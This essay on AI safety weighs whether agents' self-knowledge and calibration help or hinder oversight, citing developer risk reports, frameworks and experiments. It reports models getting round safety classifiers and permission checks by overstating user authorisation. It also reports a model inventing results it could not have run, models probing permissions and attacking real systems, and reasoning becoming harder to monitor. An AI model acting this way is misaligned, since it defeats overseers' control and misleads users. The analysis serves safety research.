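Even a perfect ability to choose what to attempt would be dangerous only if the agent pursued a harmful goal. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats ability, which it calls "means", as one of three risk factors for an AI model that misbehaves on its own initiative. In misuse, a person supplies the goal, so the danger depends on whether the model goes along with it.

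Models can differ in their propensity for unsafe behaviour independently of their self-knowledge. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse, and accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify, somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A developer who measured only how well these models predict their own success would miss that difference.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers both a model's abilities and its propensities. It sets a "tracked capability level" for situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting) combined with stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches this level when Google can no longer rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control without extra safeguards. Possible safeguards include limiting the model's affordances. Google then periodically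 assesses the remaining risk, and may accept it if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous.

Google's definition fits knowledge of an agent's setting, such as its tools and whether it can reach the internet, better than it fits forecasts of success. The framework has no separate level for what an agent knows about itself, such as that it will probably fail a repair.

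### Poor self-knowledge as evidence of safety

Some safety arguments rely on what models can't do. Phuong and colleagues propose that a model that fails their tests of stealth and situational awareness is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). On this view, a model's ignorance about itself and its surroundings is reassuring, and developers lose that reassurance as models improve.

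Anthropic's risk reports also consider reliability. The *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 lists limited reliability on complex tasks under its claim that the model can't undermine the company's alignment assessment. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview names "careful and decisive action" among the relevant capabilities. To act carefully and decisively, an agent needs some idea of which actions will work.

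Anthropic also cited poor calibration when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The weaknesses it considered disqualifying included "poor technical calibration", because the model gave estimates without hedging and made plans that ignored stated limits on laboratory space and staff. They also included poor strategic judgement, because the model made over-optimistic plans and failed to see how errors compound over many steps.

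These weaknesses are related to poor self-estimates but differ from them, because the planner is advising a person who does the work. An agent that overlooked compounding errors would also misjudge its own chances, though. If each of ten steps works 90 percent of the time, the whole plan works only about 35 percent of the time.

A determined user can compensate for some of these weaknesses. Anthropic reports that better harnesses and prompts partly remedied them, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in his AI newsletter, in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), against Anthropic's earlier decision to give Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards than its Fable models. Anthropic had made that decision partly because Opus 5 judged the scope of tasks poorly and over-engineered its work. Mowshowitz replied that the relevant measure is what a smart user can get out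 of the model, and that no such user would sit back while it wasted eight hours of an expensive study.

The objection is strong for overconfidence, because anyone with a record of the model's past results can correct for it, including someone misusing the model. It is weaker for discrimination, the model's ability to tell tasks it will complete from tasks it will fail, because adjusting the estimates can't improve that. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* similarly says that safety arguments based on missing abilities have to allow for further training, added tools, and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed on the tests.

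### Harm from false beliefs

Keeping agents ignorant of their affordances isn't safe either. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises after misjudging what they were connected to or allowed to attack. The incidents made Anthropic less certain about the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, so it raised its assessment of that risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. The September system card kept it at "low", so it treats incidents involving false beliefs as a reason for higher alignment risk, even though it treats poor calibration as a reason for lower biological risk.

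To avoid mistaking a live system for a test, an agent has to discover and use details of its deployment setting. Google tracks this ability as a danger. An agent without it would find it harder to undermine oversight but would be more likely to mistake a live system for a test.

Anthropic's automated behaviour tests measure both sides of this problem. One measure is how often a model probes its permissions and network boundaries without a task-related reason. Mythos 5.1 did this slightly less than Opus 5. Another is how often a model takes seriously harmful actions after concluding that its situation isn't real. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both did this much less than Mythos 5. The two measures don't conflict in principle, because a model that checks whether a target is real before attacking it has a good reason to probe. But careful checking and unwanted probing can look much the same in a transcript.

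A developer can avoid the problem for facts about access by telling the model those facts, as Anthropic did when it told Mythos 5 in replays that the system was live. This corrects the model's belief without making it better at discovering such facts itself. A developer can supply a token count or a clock in the same way, but not the model's chance of success, because nobody has a correct figure to give it.

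### Control over time

The same conflict arises with time. The researchers who timed coding agents consider agents that constantly misjudge time less controllable, but they also suggest that poor control over duration may help keep agents monitorable. They reason by analogy with research showing that models have little control over what they write in their reasoning, which makes that reasoning more useful to a monitor.

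They offered this conjecture as a reason to keep measuring, but their experiments didn't test it. An overseer can also time an agent with an ordinary clock, however well the agent keeps time. If poor control offers protection, much of it is already gone with GPT-6 Astra, which kept to requested times fairly well in the same researchers' later tests.

Models may also be getting better at controlling their reasoning. When Anthropic told models to follow simple instructions in their reasoning, such as not mentioning a certain word, Mythos 5.1 followed them more reliably than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

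### Knowing a limit and respecting it

An agent that knows it will fail, or that it lacks permission, can still go ahead. In one coding chat, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version had won decisively "in my runs". It had no way to run code. Anthropic's tool for translating activations into text suggested that the model was representing the results as invented. If the translation was right, better self-knowledge wouldn't have prevented the false report.

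Anthropic's internal monitoring caught cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, which made up less than 0.01 percent of the monitored responses, the model was trying to finish the user's task. Telling a model more about its access is unlikely to help when it deliberately works around a check.

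Willingness to defer therefore needs separate training and tests. It is also less useful to a harmful agent than accurate self-estimates are. An agent that reliably stops and tells its overseers when it is unsure will also do so during a harmful project, if the habit survives whatever made the agent harmful.

### Letting overseers hold the estimate

A harness can stop a hopeless run or call in a person even if the agent does not know the run is hopeless. Overseers could therefore get the estimate from an outside predictor such as TokenCast, or from a probe on the model's activations, and keep it from the agent. In principle, this preserves most of the safety benefit of accurate estimates without helping a harmful agent plan.

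There is fairly good evidence that overseers can obtain such estimates. Once work was under way, TokenCast predicted token use better than the models did. A detector based on word frequencies found false claims of success better than language models did, and probes were often better than stated confidence at predicting whether answers to factual questions were correct. Self-estimates seem to contain little knowledge specific to the model, so an overseer loses little by ignoring them.

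Outside predictors need records of similar tasks, and probes need access to activations, which customers of closed models don't have. Probes also did worse on mathematics problems. Someone misusing an open model can fit a probe as easily as its developer can.

Anthropic's response to the security incidents partly took this approach. It introduced more thorough monitoring, hardened its training and testing environments, and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These measures can work even if the model is wrong about which environment it is in.

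### What the agent learns from the overseer's estimates

The separation depends on how much of the estimate reaches the agent.

| What the overseer does with the estimate | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| Chooses tasks without explanation | Little, unless it knows how they were chosen |
| Ends runs that look hopeless | Nothing in that session, but perhaps something from its record later |
| Lets the agent see which tasks succeeded | How often it fails |
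| Shows the agent the estimate | The estimate itself |
| Trains the agent on the estimates | A lasting ability to make them |

An agent that never sees a predictor's estimates can still learn about its chance of success from which tasks it receives. Suppose the agent can do half of all tasks, and the predictor sends it 80 percent of the tasks it can do and 20 percent of those it can't. A task that reaches the agent then has an 80 percent chance of success, and an agent that knows these rates can work this out.

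An agent that sees its results learns more. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, some models quickly became more cautious after seeing their results, but they got little better at telling which tasks they could do, at least over nine contracts.

Showing the agent the estimate reveals even more, because the agent gets the predictor's full discrimination for that task just by reading the estimate, as it would read a token count. The agent loses this advantage when the session ends if the harness clears the context and keeps no memory.

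The leaked information concerns the tasks that overseers assign, which may be quite different from a harmful project. Knowledge of which tasks a model can complete doesn't seem to transfer well to other kinds of task. In BAGEN, models trained to forecast one kind of task did much worse on another. The general lesson that it is overconfident could transfer more easily, and a model may not need an overseer to learn it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut expect published research on language models' overconfidence to enter future training data, where it may help later models correct themselves.

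Training can break down the separation between the predictor and the model. If a developer rewards an agent for matching a predictor's estimates, or trains it on transcripts that contain them, the model can learn to make such estimates itself and keep that ability wherever it is used. To keep predictor and model separate, a developer would have to show estimates only to the harness and to people, remove them from any records used for training, and test whether each new version's own forecasts have improved anyway.
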